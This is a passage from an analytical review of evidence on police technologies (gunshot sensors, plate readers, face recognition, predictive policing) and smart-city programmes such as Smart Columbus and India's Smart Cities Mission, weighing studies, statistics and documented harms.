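The extra trips use up officers' time. *The Effect of ShotSpotter Technology on Police Response Times* (Topper and Ferrazares, 2023) found that Chicago police went to about 70 alerts a day, which took about 75 officer-hours. It compared districts that got sensors earlier with those that got them later or never. The published version, *The Unintended Consequences of Policing Technology* (Topper and Ferrazares, 2026), reports that once a district had sensors, officers took 13% longer to reach other emergencies and were 9% less likely to make an arrest there. The delays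 were worst on days with few officers on duty. VerBruggen points out that the alerts took an average of only about 12 minutes per officer per month. Both can be true, since an average over 12,000 officers shows little about the effect on short-staffed shifts.

Neither gunshot sensors nor cameras, nor the two combined, made police in Chicago significantly more likely to solve a shooting. *The relative and joint effects of gunshot detection technology and video surveillance* (Piza, 2025), whose team included several of the earlier researchers, compared shootings in covered places with similar shootings elsewhere. The two technologies might have worked better together because a camera can turn towards a shot that a microphone has located. The support centres were associated with a higher clearance rate for non-fatal shootings. The study included them only as a control variable, so this result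 needs following up, but it suggests that the staff who put the information together may matter more than the devices that collect it.

Some cities have had better results. A study of Winston-Salem, North Carolina, found a 24% fall in assaults and homicides, and one of Cincinnati found a 46% fall in gun assaults. Dennis Mares, the criminologist behind both, also co-wrote the St. Louis study that found no fall in violence, so researcher bias is unlikely to explain the difference. *Shootings, seizures, and speed* (Boehme, Olson and colleagues, 2025) found that police in Columbia, South Carolina, seized more guns in areas with sensors and that non-fatal shootings declined, though fatal ones did not. Connealy and colleagues note that Winston-Salem and Cincinnati covered much smaller areas than Chicago. Sensors may help when a police force has enough officers to follow up every alert. The better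 results could also be due to chance, since small areas have few shootings.

### Saving the wounded, and switching the system off

Sensors could save lives without preventing any shootings if they brought help to the wounded sooner. The University of Chicago Crime Lab's *Researchers* (2024), an opinion article published as Chicago's contract was about to expire, made this case with new data. The Crime Lab compared shootings near the borders between covered and uncovered districts, according to the Star Tribune. The share of victims who died was about four percentage points lower with sensors, against an overall rate of 17%, as quoted in an editorial on ArcaMax. With 2,124 shootings a year in the covered areas, that is about 85 lives a year. The Crime Lab put the chance that sensors saved lives on this scale at "3-in-4", well short of the usual standard of evidence.

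The number is also hard to reconcile with police records. Officers gave first aid after 160 alerts in nearly nine months of 2024, or about 220 a year, so 85 lives a year would be more than a third of everyone they helped. Chicago never used the alerts to send paramedics. A study of 627 shootings in Camden, New Jersey, found that police and ambulances arrived faster after alerts, but victims were no more likely to survive. It is plausible that the system saved fewer lives, and it would not have to save many to justify the roughly $9 million a year that Chicago spent on it.

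Chicago switched off its gunshot sensors in September 2024, and some aldermen predicted disaster. UChicago Justice Project's *Chicago After Shotspotter* found that in the areas that had lost their sensors, violent crime fell by 11% and homicide by 32% between the first nine months of 2024 and the same months of 2025. Police also reached the most urgent calls, other than those about gunshots, 4.2 minutes faster in the six months after the shutdown than in the six months before. In WTTW News' *CPD Officers Responded Faster to 911 Calls on South, West Sides* (2026), Rob Vargas, the sociologist who leads the project, said the sensors had sent officers on "wild goose chases".

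City Journal's *A Weak Justification for Dropping ShotSpotter* (2026) objects that the 4.2-minute figure compares a spring and summer with an autumn and winter, when Chicago has fewer emergencies. It adds that murders have fallen by nearly half in four years in both Chicago and the country as a whole. Both criticisms are fair. The project's second calculation avoids the seasonal problem by comparing the same months of each year. Response times improved by 2.36 minutes where there had been sensors and by 1.10 minutes where there had not, a difference of about a minute and a quarter. Topper and Ferrazares estimated that installing the sensors had slowed responses by nearly two minutes, so the two results roughly mirror each other. SoundThinking's *Evaluating Gunshot Detection Technology Impact Requires the Right Measures* disputes the analysis because the two sets of areas are not comparable.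 This objection also has some merit, since the sensors had gone to the most violent districts.

The crime figures do not show that the sensors were useless, because crime might have fallen further with them. But they do make it unlikely that the sensors had been preventing a surge in shootings. The political dispute continues. In June 2026 the city still had no replacement, and Axios' *Chicago pols clash over shot detection report* (2026) describes a council committee that planned to challenge the analysis but lost its quorum.

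### Number plate readers

A plate reader photographs passing cars, turns each plate into text and checks it against lists of stolen or wanted vehicles. Randomised trials of patrol cars with plate readers found no fall in car theft, even though the technology seemed promising because a stolen car can be identified by its plate.

*License Plate Reader (LPR) Police Patrols in Crime Hot Spots* (2011) reports a trial in northern Virginia by Cynthia Lum and colleagues, who randomly assigned 15 of 30 high-crime places to patrols with plate readers. Officers drove through each place scanning plates, then parked and kept scanning. The patrols had no detectable effect on car theft or on crime in general. In Mesa, Arizona, a squad of four officers spent 15 two-week periods patrolling randomly chosen stretches of road, using readers on some routes and checking plates manually on others. The readers led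 to more arrests and more recovered cars but no fewer thefts. CrimeSolutions rates plate-reader patrols "Ineffective" based on these trials.

Both trials are more than a decade old and were small: the Virginia one used four officers, and the Mesa one tested for effects over two weeks. The technology has also changed. According to another City Journal article, a reader on a patrol car scans a road for half an hour, while today's solar-powered cameras stand beside it day and night. Flock Safety, which sells many of these cameras, also lets an officer in one town search other towns' records. Detectives can look up where a car was last week, which the old patrols could not do.

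The best recent evidence is a 2026 working paper by the academic criminologists Mourtgos and Adams. According to Flock Safety, which supplied the deployment data but did not pay for the study, vehicle thefts fell by 11% after the cameras went live. This is a real outcome from a much more relevant system than those in the old trials, and the result is in the opposite direction. But police forces chose when to install the cameras, and car theft has fallen across the United States since 2023, so the result depends heavily on how well the comparison accounts for that national fall.

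Flock's own claims are bigger. The company said in one study that its cameras were "instrumental in solving 10 percent of reported crime in the U.S." 404 Media's *Let’s Talk About the Flock Study That Says It Solves Crime* reports that Flock employees did the work with two academics overseeing it, and that one of the academics later questioned the methods. Police1's *Study validates impact of Flock Safety’s LPR technology on crime clearance rates* reports Flock's claim that adding one camera per officer is associated with a 9.1% higher clearance rate. If that is a relative increase, a force that solves 20% of its crimes would solve about 22%, and a force of 500 officers would need 500 cameras to do it. The figure is also a correlation, and a force with money for 500 cameras probably has money for detectives too, which could explain some of the higher clearance rate.

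Evidence from Atlanta, Flock's home city, gives little support to the larger claims. Atlanta Community Press Collective's *Flock, Ring and Atlanta’s network of more than 28,000 integrated cameras* (2026) reviewed FBI data on several types of crime and found that police clearance rates had not risen as the network grew. The review has no comparison city, so clearance rates might have been lower without the cameras. Still, a tool that solved a tenth of all crime should have a visible effect on those rates in a city with so many cameras.

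### Face recognition and the problem of false alerts

Face recognition software turns a picture of a face into a list of numbers and measures how close that list is to the lists for known faces. Detectives use it after a crime to identify people in images. Police can also use it live, with cameras that scan everyone who walks past and alert officers when someone resembles a person on a watchlist.

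Live use runs into an awkward piece of arithmetic, because almost nobody who walks past is wanted. Suppose the cameras scan a million faces, 100 of which belong to wanted people, and the system spots 90 of the 100. Suppose it also wrongly flags one in every thousand of the others. That sounds accurate, but it makes about 1,000 false alerts against 90 correct ones, so only 8% of alerts are right. The result depends on the error rate:

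| Share of innocent faces wrongly flagged | False alerts | Correct alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 90 | 8% |
| 0.017% | 170 | 90 | 35% |
| 0.002% | 20 | 90 | 82% |
| 0.0003% | 3 | 90 | 97% |

The last three rates are real. Britain's National Physical Laboratory tested the system that London's Metropolitan Police use and reported in 2023 that it wrongly flagged about 0.017% of faces with 10,000 people on the watchlist, and 0.002% with 1,000. A longer list gives each passer-by more chances to look like someone on it. The 0.0003% rate comes from the Metropolitan Police's figures for the year to September 2025, when the force scanned about 3.1 million faces and counted ten false alerts.

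In the force's trials between 2016 and 2019, Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex could confirm only eight of 42 matches as correct. By 2025 nearly all matches were correct. London's cameras also scanned more wanted people per million faces than the 100 in the example, because the force uses long watchlists and picks busy places. That further raises the share of alerts that are correct. The force cannot say how many wanted people walked past undetected.

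These alerts led to 962 arrests that year, just under five for each of about 200 deployments. That is a higher yield than gunshot sensors or Newark's cameras produced, because a face alert points to a person the police already want who is a few metres from an officer, while a gunshot alert sends an officer to a place where something may have happened. Some of the people arrested would have been caught anyway, and there is no comparison area, so the arrest count cannot show whether the alerts reduced crime in London.

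In October 2025 the Metropolitan Police began a pilot in Croydon, south London, with face recognition cameras fixed to street furniture instead of vans. Early in 2026 the force reported more than 100 arrests and a fall in crime in the surrounding area. A before-and-after comparison of one area over a few months is weak evidence, for the same reasons as when a mayor uses one to judge new gunshot sensors. Without waiting for better evidence, the British government announced in January 2026 that it would raise the number of face recognition vans in England and Wales from 10 to 50.

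In the main study of face recognition and crime rates, *Police facial recognition applications and violent crime control in U.S. cities* (2024), Johnson, Johnson and colleagues followed 268 cities from 1997 to 2020. They found that homicide and serious violence fell in cities whose police gained access to the technology, relative to other cities, and that early adopters gained most. This is evidence of a measured benefit, but it is a good deal weaker than a trial. Access to the software does not show how often detectives used it, and police departments that adopt new software early may be better run in other ways. The study also covers detectives searching for a name after a crime, so it provides little evidence about live cameras in a high street.

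### The French Olympic experiment

A French law of May 2023 let the police and transport operators connect ordinary cameras to software meant to detect eight kinds of event, including abandoned bags, fires, weapons, people on the ground, dangerous crowding and people entering forbidden areas. The law ruled out face recognition. The police in Paris and the rail and metro operators used the software around the 2024 Olympics.

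The official evaluation committee, chaired by the senior judge Christian Vigouroux, reported in January 2025 that results varied widely by task and by operator. The software was good at spotting people in forbidden areas, where the rule is simple and the camera looks at a fixed line. It was bad at detecting fires and people who had fallen. For abandoned objects, the national railway's system raised 270 alerts, of which 62% were false and only 21 (8%) were useful to staff, the same share as in the first row of the table above.

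The French trial therefore failed at an earlier stage than the gunshot sensors did. ShotSpotter detects gunfire much better than residents report it, but the benefit is lost after detection. In France, the software did not improve detection for several of the eight events. The vision software of 2026 is better and may well recognise an abandoned suitcase more reliably, but staff would still have to walk over to it.

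## Did predictive policing reduce crime?

Predictive policing is meant to get officers to the right place, or the right person, before a crime happens, whereas cameras, gunshot sensors and face recognition give police information about what is happening now or has just happened. The software uses records of past crimes to estimate where the next ones are most likely, or who is most likely to commit or suffer them. *Crime is Terribly Revealing* (Mastrobuoni, 2019) cites a survey in which 38% of US police agencies were using predictive policing in 2012 and another 22% planned to by 2017. McKinsey's 2018 smart-city forecast attributed some of its projected gains to predictive policing.

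Forecasts of places and forecasts of people need separate treatment. An error about a person can bring the police to an innocent family's door, which is more serious than an hour of patrol wasted on the wrong street. Researchers have also tested place forecasts in randomised trials, but not the best-known lists of people.

In both cases, a forecast can prevent crime only if officers act on it, and their actions may work or fail for reasons unrelated to the software.

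### How the aftershock model works

The best-known product was PredPol, later renamed Geolitica. It grew out of work by the Los Angeles police and university researchers around 2010 and became the most widely used predictive policing software in the United States, according to *What Works in American Policing*, a series from the R Street Institute, a think tank.

Its designers borrowed a model from seismology. After a large earthquake, smaller ones follow nearby and gradually die away. Burglaries behave a little like this, because a burglar who found an easy house may come back or try the one next door. Mohler, Short and colleagues, in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing* (2015), divide a city into boxes of 150 by 150 metres, about the size of a city block, and estimate the rate of crime in each box at time t as:

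λ(t) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here λ is the expected number of crimes per day in the box at that moment. The background rate μ reflects whatever makes the box risky all year round, such as a badly lit car park. The sum adds a contribution from every earlier crime in the box, where tᵢ is the time of crime i. Each crime sets off θ further crimes on average, after an average delay of 1/ω days, so the extra risk fades faster when ω is larger.

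Suppose a box has a background rate of 0.02 crimes a day, or about seven a year, and each crime sets off 0.2 more on average, with an average delay of ten days, so ω is 0.1. The day after a burglary, the extra risk is 0.2 × 0.1 × e^(−0.1), or about 0.018. This nearly doubles the total rate to 0.038, but the chance of a crime in the box that day is still less than 4%. After a month, the extra risk has fallen to 0.001.

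The software has to estimate which crimes were aftershocks, because this can't be observed directly. It starts with a guess at μ, θ and ω, calculates the probability that each crime in the past year was set off by an earlier one, uses those probabilities to improve the guess, and repeats these steps until the estimates stop changing much. It then ranks the boxes, and officers receive a map of the top 20 to patrol when they are free.

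### Los Angeles and Kent

Mohler and colleagues first tested accuracy alone. In two districts of Kent, England, and in the Southwest division of Los Angeles, the software and a professional crime analyst each chose 20 boxes for every 12-hour shift. The researchers then counted the crimes inside boxes that officers had not been told to patrol. The Kent analyst spent three to four hours a day on the task and focused on places linked to known prolific offenders, while the Los Angeles analyst mostly followed recent clusters of crime.

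| District | Share of land in the boxes | Crimes in the analyst's boxes | Crimes in the software's boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maidstone, Kent | 0.11% | 6.8% | 9.8% |
| Sevenoaks, Kent | 0.12% | 4.0% | 6.8% |
| Southwest, Los Angeles | 1.3% | 2.1% | 4.7% |

The software predicted 1.4 to 2.2 times as much crime as the professional analysts did, but more than 90% of crimes in all three districts happened outside the boxes it marked.

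The researchers then tested whether better maps led to less crime, in three Los Angeles divisions over 510 days. Each day, officers got either the software's map or the analyst's, chosen at random. The maps looked the same, and officers did not know there were two kinds. On software days, every 1,000 minutes of patrol in the boxes was associated with about one fewer crime. At average patrol levels, this comes to 4.3 fewer crimes a week in each division, a 7.4% reduction. On analyst days, the estimated effect was about half as large and not statistically significant.

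The 7.4% figure is much weaker evidence than a randomised trial would normally provide, because only the map officers carried was randomised, not how long they spent in the boxes. Officers went to the boxes when they were free, and they had less free time on days with many emergency calls, which may also have been days with more crime. Low patrol time and high crime would then go together even if the patrols had no effect.

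The same problem affects analyst days, so comparing the two effects is fairer. But the difference between them is about 0.5 crimes per 1,000 minutes, with a standard error of about 0.7, so it could easily be due to chance. The 7.4% fall is also surprisingly large. In Southwest, the only division where the researchers measured the boxes' share of crime without patrols, it was 4.7%, so patrols would have had to prevent more crime than the boxes contained. Mohler and colleagues suggest that offenders who saw a patrol car stayed at home for hours, which could explain this, but they did not test it.

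In the Foothill division, police recorded 346 crimes on the 62 days they used the software's forecasts and 347 on the 62 days they used the analysts'. In North Hollywood, they recorded an average of 8.7 crimes a day with the software and 8.9 with the analysts. If the software prevented about 4% more crime than the analysts, as the estimates imply, the trial was probably too small to detect the difference. The trial therefore supports the claim that the software forecast crime better, but doesn't establish whether using its forecasts reduced crime.

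Five of the seven authors had a stake in the result. George Mohler and Jeffrey Brantingham co-founded PredPol, and three others sat on its board of advisers. They disclosed these ties in the paper. The ties are a good reason to want the same result from researchers with no stake in the company, though they don't make the crime counts wrong.

Other evidence on PredPol is thin. Crime fell by 8% and 9% in the two Atlanta zones that tried it in 2013 and rose in the zones without it, but two zones are too few to rule out other causes. The Los Angeles police department's inspector general concluded that there was too little data to show that PredPol reduced crime.

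### Shreveport and Philadelphia

In 2012 the police in Shreveport, Louisiana, ran a trial that isolated the effect of using forecasts, described in RAND's *Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment* (2014). The department's own model used past property crime, complaints about disorder, juvenile arrests and the season to estimate the chance of a property crime in each block over the next month. Three districts sent officers on overtime to the blocks with the highest estimates. Three matched districts also sent officers on overtime to prevent property crime, but to places where crimes had recently clustered. One district in each pair was chosen at random to get the forecasts.

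RAND found no significant difference in property crime. The trial covered only six districts, so it could have missed a moderate effect. The police also never held the planned monthly strategy meetings, and the hours officers spent on the programme fell by more than 60% between the first month and the last. Another possible explanation is that the forecasts added little to what officers already knew. The predicted blocks changed so little that the department soon decided to update its forecasts monthly instead of weekly.

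The trial's best result came in its first four months, when property crime in two of the forecast districts was 35% lower than in the matched districts. The commander there assigned officers solely to this work, gave them their own sergeant and had them question residents after each burglary. The benefit disappeared as the officers' hours fell, as did the drop in violence in Newark when the extra camera operator and patrol cars left. The four months were picked out afterwards, so the figure probably exaggerates the effect, but it suggests that the officers' work mattered more than the forecasts.

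*The Philadelphia predictive policing experiment* (Ratcliffe, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) tested what police should do with a forecast. It randomly divided 20 police districts into four groups of five. One group carried on as usual. In the other three, officers heard at the start of each shift which three blocks the HunchLab software had picked. One of those three groups also got a marked police car to patrol the blocks, and another got an unmarked car. The trial covered property crime for three months in the summer of 2015 and, after the districts were randomly reassigned, violent crime for three months that winter.

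Districts with marked cars had 31% fewer property crimes in and around the chosen blocks than districts that carried on as usual. Unmarked cars and briefings alone made no clear difference. The 31% difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.21), and the margin of error ran from a 73% fall to a 78% rise. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Place-Based Predictive Policing* (2025), Jerry Ratcliffe said the reduction came to three crimes over three months in three patrolled blocks. Violent crime was higher in two of the treated groups than in the control group, but the numbers were too small for this to mean much.

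Practical problems also weakened the trial. Researchers who rode along on 101 shifts found that at least half the cars were in their target areas for less than four of the eight hours. The software had to choose three blocks in every district, even quiet ones, which made it less accurate. It also shuffled its choices slightly, because officers in another city had complained that going back to the same block was boring.

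### Why small boxes are hard to test

Officers can't patrol a whole district at once, so software designers forecast crime for boxes as small as a single block. But so little crime happens on one block during one shift that any benefit is hard to detect.

Philadelphia's figures show how hard it is to detect a reduction in crime. In the five districts that carried on as usual, the target areas had 68 property crimes and 24 violent crimes in three months. If patrols in five similar districts prevented a fifth of these, which would be a good result for any police tactic, there would be only about 14 fewer property crimes and 5 fewer violent ones.

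| | Property crime | Violent crime |
|---|---|---|
| Crimes without patrols, over three months | 68 | 24 |
| Crimes with patrols | 54 | 19 |
| Difference to detect | 14 | 5 |
| Typical difference from chance alone | 11 | 7 |
| Chance of a statistically significant result | 23% | 11% |
| Length of trial needed for an 80% chance | about 15 months | nearly 4 years |

These figures assume that crimes are independent and that the districts are otherwise identical. Real districts differ, so the true chances of detecting a benefit are lower. A trial like this would miss a worthwhile benefit at least three times out of four.

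Small boxes also make the software look bad in a simple check of its forecasts. A 2023 analysis compared about 23,600 of Geolitica's predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, with reported crimes. They almost never matched, according to the R Street Institute. But most boxes will be empty when boxes are small and shifts are short. Even in the Los Angeles trial, where the software beat the analysts, its 4,680 boxes in Southwest contained only 46 crimes, or about one for every hundred boxes. Judging the software would require knowing whether an ordinary map of last year's crimes would have done better in Plainfield. The low hit rate is a bigger problem for selling the software, since an officer who finds nothing in 99 of 100 predicted boxes will soon stop going to them.

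### The robbers of Milan

The most favourable study comes from Milan. In 2008 the Polizia, one of the city's two police forces, began using KeyCrime, software that a police officer named Mario Venturi had written in his spare time. It links robberies of shops and banks that the same people seem to have committed, and uses the pattern to predict when and where they will rob next, rather than looking for dangerous streets.

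Milan is a good place to test this because two police forces, the Polizia and the Carabinieri, patrol different sectors and swap them about every six hours. Which force handles a robbery therefore depends largely on luck, and only the Polizia had the software. Mastrobuoni found that the two forces were equally good at solving the first robbery in a series, when the software had no earlier robbery to work from. For later robberies in a series, the Polizia were eight percentage points more likely to make an arrest, a large gain given that the two forces together solved only 14% of robberies. The difference appeared only after the Polizia had updated the software with the previous robbery, which took about a day. This makes it harder to argue that the Polizia were simply better at chasing repeat offenders.

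This study has evidence on crime itself as well as on clearance. Bank robberies in Milan had been rising, but the trend reversed sharply compared with other large Italian cities at about the time police started using the software. This evidence is less convincing than the result on arrests because it comes from a single city, where something else could have changed in 2008. But a reduction in crime is plausible. Milan had only about 13 active groups of robbers in a given month, and 60% of identified offenders robbed again within a week, so catching one group could prevent several robberies.

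The study is more independent than PredPol's, but not fully independent. According to a case study in the REF, Britain's national assessment of university research, KeyCrime's founder approached Mastrobuoni about the research, and the results then created interest in the software and helped the founder leave the police to run the company. Mastrobuoni used data from the police and the Italian Banking Association, and his design doesn't depend on anyone's good faith, but no other city has published a comparable test.

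KeyCrime had advantages that place forecasts lack. It dealt with a crime that victims nearly always report and can describe, and with a few offenders who kept doing the same thing. It also helped officers catch a particular group, whereas a PredPol box gives them no idea whom to look for.

### Lists of people

Software that predicts individuals' risk of involvement in violence relies on the fact that a small number of people are involved in much of a city's serious violence. Chicago's police began using the Strategic Subject List, or "heat list", in 2012. Research had shown that people arrested with a future homicide victim were more likely to be killed themselves, so the model scored people by their links to victims.

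John Hollywood of RAND described the results of Chicago's predictive list in the National Academies' *Person-Based Predictive Policing* (2025). The first version named 426 people whom the model rated about 500 times as likely as the average resident to be killed. Over the next year, three of Chicago's 405 homicide victims were on the list.

Those three deaths amount to a risk of about 0.7% for the 426 people on the list, against about 0.015% for the average resident of a city of 2.7 million. The people on the list therefore faced about 50 times the average risk, not 500 times. At 500 times, about 32 of them would have died. Even protecting all of them perfectly would have prevented fewer than 1% of the city's homicides.

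Chicago police treated the Strategic Subject List, made up mostly of possible victims of gun violence, as a list of suspects. Some officers visited people to warn them that they were on it, and others stopped them in the street. According to the R Street Institute, a RAND evaluation of the first version found that people on the list were more likely to be arrested but no less likely to be shot, and that the list did not reduce gun violence.

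A later version used more information, including age, past arrests and gang membership, and gave the people in its top group a 27 to 35% chance of shooting someone or being shot within 18 months. But the list became far too long to act on. Tech Policy Press' *Politicians Move to Limit Predictive Policing After Years of Controversial Failures* reports that it eventually covered more than 400,000 people, roughly one Chicagoan in seven.

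Prediction may not have been the main weakness of predictive policing. In Philadelphia, Ratcliffe and a colleague asked police analysts and a gun-violence task force to name the people in their districts most likely to cause serious harm, and a simple algorithm did much better than either group. As with PredPol, it was easier to improve the forecasts than to reduce crime.

### What does the software add to the patrol?

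*The Effectiveness of Big Data-Driven Predictive Policing* (Lee et al., 2024), a review cited by both supporters and critics, found 161 studies of forecasts of where crime would occur. In 155 of them, researchers only tested a model on old data. Of the 134 studies that measured accuracy this way, 130 reported good results, probably more because of which studies get published than because of how good the models are. Police acted on the forecasts in only six studies, five of which reported some benefit.

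Few of the five favorable studies provide much evidence about software. One tested hot spots in Lowell, Massachusetts, that researchers had picked from emergency calls and officers' local knowledge. Another, of traffic enforcement in Nashville, gave no information about a control group. The review also wrongly counts Philadelphia's 31% fall as a significant effect. PredPol's Los Angeles trial isn't among the six studies because Lee and colleagues excluded systems that use only crime records.

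In the Cardiff study, police used hospital records, which include many injuries that nobody reports to the police, to decide where to send officers and point cameras. Hospital admissions for violence fell from seven to five per 100,000 people, while in comparable cities they rose from five to eight. The new information may have mattered more than any algorithm.

Hot spots policing is a useful comparison for place forecasts because it needs no forecasting software. The police map past crimes, find the few blocks with the most and send officers there. *Hot spots policing of small geographic areas effects on crime* (Braga, Turchan and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 78 tests of this approach and found that 62 reported noteworthy reductions in crime. The average effect was small, and smaller in the randomised trials, but still statistically significant. Crime in neighbouring areas was more likely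 to fall than to rise. A forecast is therefore worth paying for only if it finds better places to send officers than a map of past crimes does.

The Shreveport trial was the most direct test of that, and it found no difference. In Los Angeles the software beat the analysts, but its choices suggest why this may not have mattered much. In Southwest, 97% of the software's boxes appeared on the next day's map too, and 62% were still there a month later. The analyst kept only 27% from one day to the next. The aftershock part of the formula apparently moved few boxes, and most of the software's advantage probably came from staying with places that had high crime all year, while the analyst followed the most recent burglaries. A department could do much the same by counting a year of crimes in each block. Mohler and colleagues compared the software with maps of the last three and seven days, which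 it beat easily, but not with a map of the whole year.

Risk terrain modelling identifies risky places by their combination of features that tend to attract crime, such as bus stops, liquor stores and vacant buildings. Marchment and Gill (2021), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of risk terrain modelling (RTM)*, pooled studies of its accuracy and found that almost half of later incidents happened in the riskiest 10% of places. This measures only forecasting accuracy, and capturing crimes is much easier when a forecast flags 10% of a city than when it flags 1%. But the R Street Institute reports that evaluations in Newark, Kansas City, Colorado Springs and other cities also found less crime where police and their partners acted on the maps. The advantage may be that the maps show why a place is risky, which helps cities decide what to do. If a vacant building makes a corner dangerous,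 the city can board it up. A PredPol box gives no reason for the danger, and police usually respond by driving through it.

Focused deterrence is the closest comparison for lists of people judged to be at risk. Police, social services and community figures identify the people most likely to be involved in shootings, warn them directly what will happen if the violence continues, and offer help with leaving it behind. A systematic review of two dozen evaluations found that most of these programmes clearly reduced violence, often by a large amount. Chicago's list starts from the same idea about who is at risk and differs mainly in what happens after people are identified.

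### How supporters reply

Ratcliffe argues that people compare predictive policing with the wrong alternative. Police have always predicted crime, he said at the National Academies workshop, usually when a sergeant sent extra officers to a neighbourhood with a bad reputation. An algorithm's inputs can be examined, unlike that sergeant's reasoning. Scott Mourtgos, whose working paper on plate readers found a fall in car thefts, made the same point about lists of people. This is a fair argument for open models, but not for commercial products whose workings are secret. Chicago, for example, refused to disclose which variables drove its scores.

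Supporters can also argue that the problem in the trials was more often the policing than the prediction. Shreveport's officers ran out of hours, Philadelphia's police cars were often outside the forecast areas, and Chicago's officers had almost no guidance. Lee and colleagues similarly conclude that a forecast needs a police response designed for it. But cities have to use the software with the police departments they already have. And if the benefit depends on dedicated officers, close supervision and steady funding, the hot spots trials suggest that those may also work with an ordinary map.

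Mastrobuoni defends a narrower kind of prediction, which uses offenders' habits against them. In *Do Algorithms Help to Reduce Crime?* (Project Syndicate, 2022), he argued that this is a good investment for now, though criminals may eventually change their habits. His data suggest they would make less money if they did, because robbers who started robbing other kinds of business took less.

### Harms, court cases and bans

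The clearest legal finding concerns Pasco County, Florida. From 2011 the sheriff's office used arrest histories and other records to list about 1,000 "prolific offenders", some of them children, and repeatedly sent deputies to their homes, often at night. Former deputies said their superiors wanted them to make life so unpleasant for these people that they would move away or sue. Four residents sued, and in a 2024 settlement the sheriff's office paid them $105,000, admitted violating residents' constitutional rights, and agreed never to run such a programme again.

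Another harm comes from the data. If police record more drug arrests in a neighbourhood because they patrol it more, software trained on those arrests will send them back, and they will make more arrests there. In a simulation, researchers fed Oakland's drug-arrest records into an algorithm like PredPol's and found that it would have concentrated patrols in mostly Black neighbourhoods. PredPol itself used reports of crimes such as burglary, which usually come from victims, so the feedback from its forecasts should be weaker. In Indianapolis, where police acted on forecasts that combined crime and drug overdoses, researchers found no disproportionate effect on arrests of minorities.

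The LASER programme in Los Angeles created the same feedback loop by scoring people. It gave residents five points each for things like a violent crime on their record, gang membership or being on parole. Too many people ended up with the same score, so the police added a point for every police contact. Officers then sought out and stopped the people with the highest scores, which raised their scores further. Someone with 10 points who was stopped six times would overtake someone with 15 without doing anything wrong.

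A forecast may also change what the police are allowed to do. In the United States, an officer needs reasonable suspicion to stop someone, which means specific facts about that person. Legal scholars worry that officers will use a computer's warning about a street or a person in place of those facts. Courts, including the federal appeals court that heard *United States v. Curry*, have only begun to consider this.

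Several of the best-known programmes have ended. Los Angeles shut down LASER in 2019, after its inspector general found no strong evidence that it had reduced crime and raised concerns about civil rights. The city dropped PredPol in 2020. Chicago retired its list in 2019, after its inspector general found the scores unreliable. Santa Cruz, California, where PredPol was founded, became the first American city to ban predictive policing in 2020. Since February 2025 the European Union's AI Act has banned systems that profile people to forecast whether they will commit a crime, but not systems that forecast where crime will happen.

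Police still use predictive tools under other names. New York's police use an in-house tool called Patternizr to find burglaries and robberies that the same person may have committed, much like the part of KeyCrime that worked in Milan. SoundThinking bought HunchLab in 2018 and later took over Geolitica's customers. It now sells crime forecasts in a package that includes its gunshot sensors.

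## Did smart-city programmes improve city life?

A smart-city programme tries to improve much of what a city does at once, whereas gunshot sensors and crime forecasts each do one job for the police. The city fits sensors to streets, buses, bins and water pipes, sends the readings to a shared data platform, and usually builds a control centre where staff watch the results and direct the response. The aims are shorter journeys, lower energy use, safer streets and better public services. Of the technologies sold to cities, this one comes closest to the clean, safe and well-run city of *AI 2027*, and forecasters, including McKinsey in 2018, have quantified its expected benefits.

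### Why a city is harder to evaluate than a camera

Researchers evaluate a camera by comparing the number of crimes near it with the number at a similar corner without one. A smart-city programme is harder to evaluate because it changes dozens of things in the same few years. If bus journeys get shorter, the cause could be the bus trackers, the new traffic signals, a rebuilt road, or a factory closure.

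Finding a comparison city is also difficult, because governments often choose cities by competition, and a city that wins probably has better managers than one that loses. Economists sometimes get round this by comparing winners with runners-up, as they have done for American counties that competed for large factories, but this method is weak when there is only one winner. Columbus, Ohio, beat six other finalists to win the US government's Smart City Challenge in 2016. Even if the programme had no effect, Columbus would have a one in seven chance of improving more than all six, so the comparison could never reach the usual standard of statistical significance.

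Cities also tend to set targets they can meet by buying equipment. A city that promises 1,000 sensors can show it installed them, even if nobody uses the readings.

### Smart Columbus

Columbus received $40 million from the US Department of Transportation and $10 million from the Paul G. Allen Family Foundation, according to the local public broadcaster WOSU (2021). City, county and state contributions added $19 million. The City of Columbus' *Technical Application* lists the expected outcomes under the heading "A Safer, More Mobile and Accessible City".

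The federal money mainly paid for eight projects, including a data platform, cars that exchange warnings with each other and with traffic signals, an app for planning trips that combine different kinds of transport, and a driverless shuttle. When the five years ended in 2021, WOSU reported some gains and some failures. Mayor Andrew Ginther defended the programme, saying the city had deployed every technology with prosperity and equity in mind. He was describing the city's aims and what it deployed, not the effects on residents.

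The shuttle was meant to connect residents of Linden, a poor neighbourhood, to buses and services, but it carried passengers for only about two weeks in February 2020, until it braked suddenly and a rider fell from a seat. The city then used it to move about 130,000 meals' worth of food from a local pantry. This was useful during the pandemic, but it was not the promised outcome, and a van would have done the job just as well.

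The programme also included a randomised trial, which is rare for a smart city. Researchers assigned about 140 pregnant women on low incomes either to the usual transport to medical appointments or to an improved service they could book on demand. One motive was the city's high rate of infant deaths. Even if one in every hundred babies died, a group that size would have only one or two deaths on average. The trial could therefore show whether women used the rides, but it was too small to show whether more babies survived.

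The best-measured result was for electric cars, which the city promoted with a grant from the Allen foundation. The region met its goal of raising their share of new car sales from about 0.4% to 1.8%. Some of that rise would have happened anyway, since their national share roughly doubled over the same years, to about 2%, but the share in Columbus rose faster from a lower starting point.

The headline economic benefit came from a model. The evaluators ran ten scenarios, using programme and project costs as key inputs, along with survey data (USDOT 2022). The short-run part covers 2017 to 2021, when most of the effect of such a programme is the spending itself. A model like this would also have shown job gains if the city had spent the same money on repainting bridges. The long-run part projected productivity gains and travel changes that nobody had yet observed.

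Costs were easier to establish than benefits. USDOT's *The Cost of the Smart Columbus Operating System* (2022) puts the data platform at about $16 million over two years, equal to nearly a quarter of the $69 million in grants and local contributions. The pandemic cut traffic sharply in 2020, just as several projects were ready to test, so evaluators could not have separated its effect on travel from that of the projects.

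### India's Smart Cities Mission

India's programme, the Smart Cities Mission, was far larger. The national government launched it in June 2015 and chose 100 cities through a competition. It gave them five years, then extended the deadline several times, finally to March 2025. The mission promised basic infrastructure, a decent quality of life, a clean and sustainable environment, and "smart" solutions.

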